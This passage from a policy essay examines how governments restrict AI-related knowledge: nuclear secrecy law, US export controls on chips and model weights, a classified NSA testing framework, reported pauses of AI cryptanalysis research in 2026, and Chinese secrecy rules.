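No court has applied the Atomic Energy Act to an AI system. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that courts would find a violation even if a model used only public sources. That seems too confident, because the *Progressive* case ended without settling that question. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct it. In that case, governments might do better to restrict access to uranium.

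So far, officials have worked with companies instead of suing them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous knowledge in 2024. Its staff can judge whether an answer reveals secrets that most people at Anthropic aren't allowed to know. In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Zhang and Henderson point out that such private talks may suit a few big labs, but smaller developers need published rules.

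### Export rules, from neural networks to model weights

In 2018 Congress told the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security. That November the department asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI. Its examples of AI included neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, speech processing and software that works with ordinary language. A rule on all of these would have covered most of what NeurIPS publishes. But the department said it wasn't trying to extend its rules to fundamental research, and many companies and universities warned it against overly broad controls.

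The department's list had covered nearly the whole field, but the first AI rule to follow was narrow, and most researchers never noticed it. In January 2020 the department put a temporary control on one kind of software for analysing satellite and aerial images. The rule covered only programs that let a user do all of the following: mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, adjust those examples for size, colour and rotation, train a neural network on them, and then find more such objects. Companies needed a licence to send this software anywhere except Canada, but published software stayed exempt.

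Since October 2022 the US government has concentrated on hardware, restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has revised the limits several times. Chips are much easier to control than papers because only a few companies can make the best ones, customs officers can inspect shipments, and buyers can't download a copy of a chip.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of safety tests. It also ordered a study of open-weight models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that officials watch for new risks. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

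Biden's officials tried to control closed weights in their last week. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again starting at 10²⁶ operations. The number is easier to picture in chips:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

A leading chip of that time could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, a company with 29,000 such chips would take about 100 days to reach the threshold. The rule exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a licence would achieve little if a foreign government could download something better.

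In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It objected mainly to the rule's limits on how many chips other countries could buy, which it thought would burden companies and offend allies. Two months later the White House published an AI plan that encouraged American companies to release open models, because it wanted the rest of the world to build on them instead of Chinese ones. That aim gives the US government good reason not to classify the field.

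### Andreessen's claim and the calls for a secret project

In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* that Biden officials had talked about classifying the mathematics behind AI. He said he had met them that spring and asked how they could lock the technology down when universities everywhere taught the mathematics. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to AI if it had to.

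Andreessen named no official, no supporting document has become public, and nobody from the administration is known to have confirmed the story. He had reasons to tell it, since he invests in AI companies and had backed Trump in the election. An official may well have said something like this in an argument, but it would have been a poor description of what the government could do. The government classified physics relevant to nuclear weapons under a statute written for that purpose, and no such statute covers mathematics. In the same months, the administration's review was moving towards leaving open models unrestricted.

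Others wanted more secrecy. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that AI labs guarded their most important ideas about as well as an ordinary start-up would. He expected the US government to take over the race to superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 and move the research into secure buildings. That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people, but Congress has not done so.

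A state-run project might keep spies out better than a company can. It would also answer to elected officials, at least in theory, and the research would fall under the ordinary classification rules because the government would own it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They thought China would see such a project as a threat and might sabotage it. The project would be hard to hide, since the data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city.

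In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The comparison was about effort and money and had little to do with secrecy, since the programme is meant to share government data and computers with companies and universities.

### A secret framework with voluntary tests

By 2026 models were good enough at finding security flaws that the Trump administration wanted early access to them. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

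The order also required officials to design a voluntary system within 60 days. Under this system, a company can ask whether its unfinished model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Officials help the company choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can use the model to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. The order doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", even for frontier models.

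The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but would not reveal its contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified, and although the framework itself is not, the public can't read it.

There is a fair argument for keeping the tests secret. A published list of attacks that worry the NSA would give hackers ideas, and a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them. It's much harder to see why the procedure has to be secret too. In October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as a de facto licensing system and lists basic facts that outsiders couldn't find out, such as which models it covered and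 whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several, but he named neither the models nor his sources. He approved of this arrangement, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime. A company that waits because officials ask it to is still following a voluntary process, at least on paper. But companies also know that officials can cause problems for them. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift some limits on military uses of its models, and Anthropic went to court.

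### The requests to pause code-breaking research

The most direct restriction so far concerns cryptography. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the government over the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

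The pauses apparently began in the autumn. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people told Reuters that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. OpenAI reportedly paused more recently. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report from 3 December that the NSA had asked the two companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency.

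The government first spoke publicly on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

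Anthropic and OpenAI followed with their joint statement on 5 December. They said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, and that the new post-quantum standards didn't share them. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They were also making it harder for anyone, including their own staff, to use their models to develop new attacks on common codes. Anthropic published the statement without mentioning any pause.

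The next day Reuters reported that the NSA had already shown the companies its proposals for security clearances and a first look at important findings. The agency might also want limits on what commercial customers can do with the models. The information about these proposals comes from the same two unnamed people.

| Subject | On the record | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Weaknesses in some encryption now in use | Wider breaks may be possible with enough computing power |
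| Pauses | Nobody has confirmed or denied them directly | Research on hold at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| The NSA's role | Protecting companies from spies | Asking the companies to pause |
| Limits on customers | The companies are adding safeguards | The NSA may require limits |
| New rules | None announced | Clearances and a first look at findings |
| Unreleased models | Voluntary early access | Officials have rejected or delayed several |

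On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, according to The Straits Times. It added that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people, and that its help would let the companies develop at full speed. But the agency didn't say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Several news organisations separately reported that it had, and neither company has contradicted them. The NSA very probably made the request, though the exact terms are much less certain.

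A published paper shows the pause doesn't cover everything. On 30 November Anthropic released results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum codes. One was a new attack on certain lattices, which threatens nobody today because it would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic withheld the findings that affect codes in use. It may also have finished the published work before October, as a lab can stop research and still publish what it has.

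### Could the NSA make its requests compulsory?

The companies could refuse a request, and it isn't obvious which law the NSA would use if they did. The Commerce Department has usually handled controls on encryption, and its export list already includes some tools for breaking codes. The department could perhaps require a licence before a lab showed an unpublished attack to a foreign employee. But a lab that published the attack would fall under the usual exemption, so this would work only with a company that agreed not to publish it.

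Government pressure can violate the First Amendment even without a formal order. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers notices that listed books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this was unconstitutional informal censorship. In 2024 the court repeated that officials may persuade companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them. A lab that felt threatened could therefore sue, but a lab that agreed with the NSA or wanted its goodwill would have no reason to. Outsiders would struggle to bring a case because they wouldn't know about the research.

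This makes the 2026 arrangement quite different from the voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in 1981. Under the 1981 scheme, the NSA had to deal with scattered professors who wanted to publish, and it made the terms public. The NSA can now speak to a few companies that had already mostly stopped publishing their methods.

### The argument over the pauses

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" on a podcast broadcast on 6 December, and said the government was right to decide that it should settle how such work was done and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case. OpenAI has a commercial reason to agree, because the government is a customer and a potential regulator, but it is also giving up research that could have brought it a lot of prestige.

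The fear of theft is the best argument for stopping the research as well as hiding the results, because spies can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. If Chinese agents are already inside the labs, as officials may believe, China may also get each new attack the labs find. Better codes exist, but installing them everywhere will take years.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research themselves. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the unnamed sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some people estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate is right, and if Chinese labs are working on the same problems, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this area.

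Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, accepts part of the government's case. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and says researchers should delay disclosing a flaw when people need time to repair it. But she objects to slowing discovery itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which codes are safe. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, and would gain if customers took her advice. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her warning about slowing research in their joint statement, which was probably the strongest complaint they could make in public.

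If the NSA saw the findings first, it might also have a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired, since the flaw could help it read foreign messages. Daniel Castro, who works at a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed NSA efforts to weaken encryption. The agency had influenced a government standard for generating cryptographic keys, which officials later withdrew. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limits on research would leave Americans more exposed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major technology companies agree.

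In this case, though, the NSA told people to replace the weak codes instead of keeping the flaws to itself. Its warning came sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

Goldwasser's distinction between hiding an attack and stopping the search for new ones seems right for most of this research. Hiding a working attack for a year gives banks and browsers time to change their codes, and they already know what to install. Stopping the search would keep them from learning what else is broken. That conclusion would change if the labs couldn't protect their findings from spies, but only the labs and the intelligence agencies have the evidence to judge that.

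Clearances would be another problem because many of the labs' experts aren't American. Companies would have to get exemptions for them or keep them out of the research. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Officials similarly told the physicist Keith Brueckner that his own fusion inventions were classified.

### What China restricts

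The Chinese government has broader secrecy powers. Its state secrets law lists science and technology among the subjects that officials may classify. A revision in effect since May 2024 also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. Outsiders can't see how officials use these powers, so some Chinese AI research may well be classified. But Chinese companies and universities still publish a great deal, and official policy encourages open-source AI.

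China also controls technology exports through a list. In August 2020 it added several AI methods, including some for speech and for recommending content to users based on their data. Trump had just ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, and the change meant the company might need Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in the sale. The timing suggests that officials cared more about having a say in that sale than about keeping algorithms secret.

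China has also scrutinized companies that leave the country. Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded by Chinese engineers and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The following month, China's commerce ministry said it would investigate whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment.

Chinese officials also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025. They worried that travellers might give away confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as had happened with a Huawei executive in Canada in 2018. The officials gave these instructions privately, so it's hard to know how many people they affected.

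In the spring of 2023, CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many overseas universities from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference proceedings, citing rules on sending data abroad. This made Chinese science in general harder to follow, but it mattered less for machine learning, because Chinese researchers in the field post preprints in English and submit papers to the same conferences as everyone else.

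The Chinese government has so far done little to stop companies from giving their AI models away, even though anyone in Washington can download them. But in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, The Information reported that some of the company's employees had to hand in their passports and couldn't travel abroad freely.
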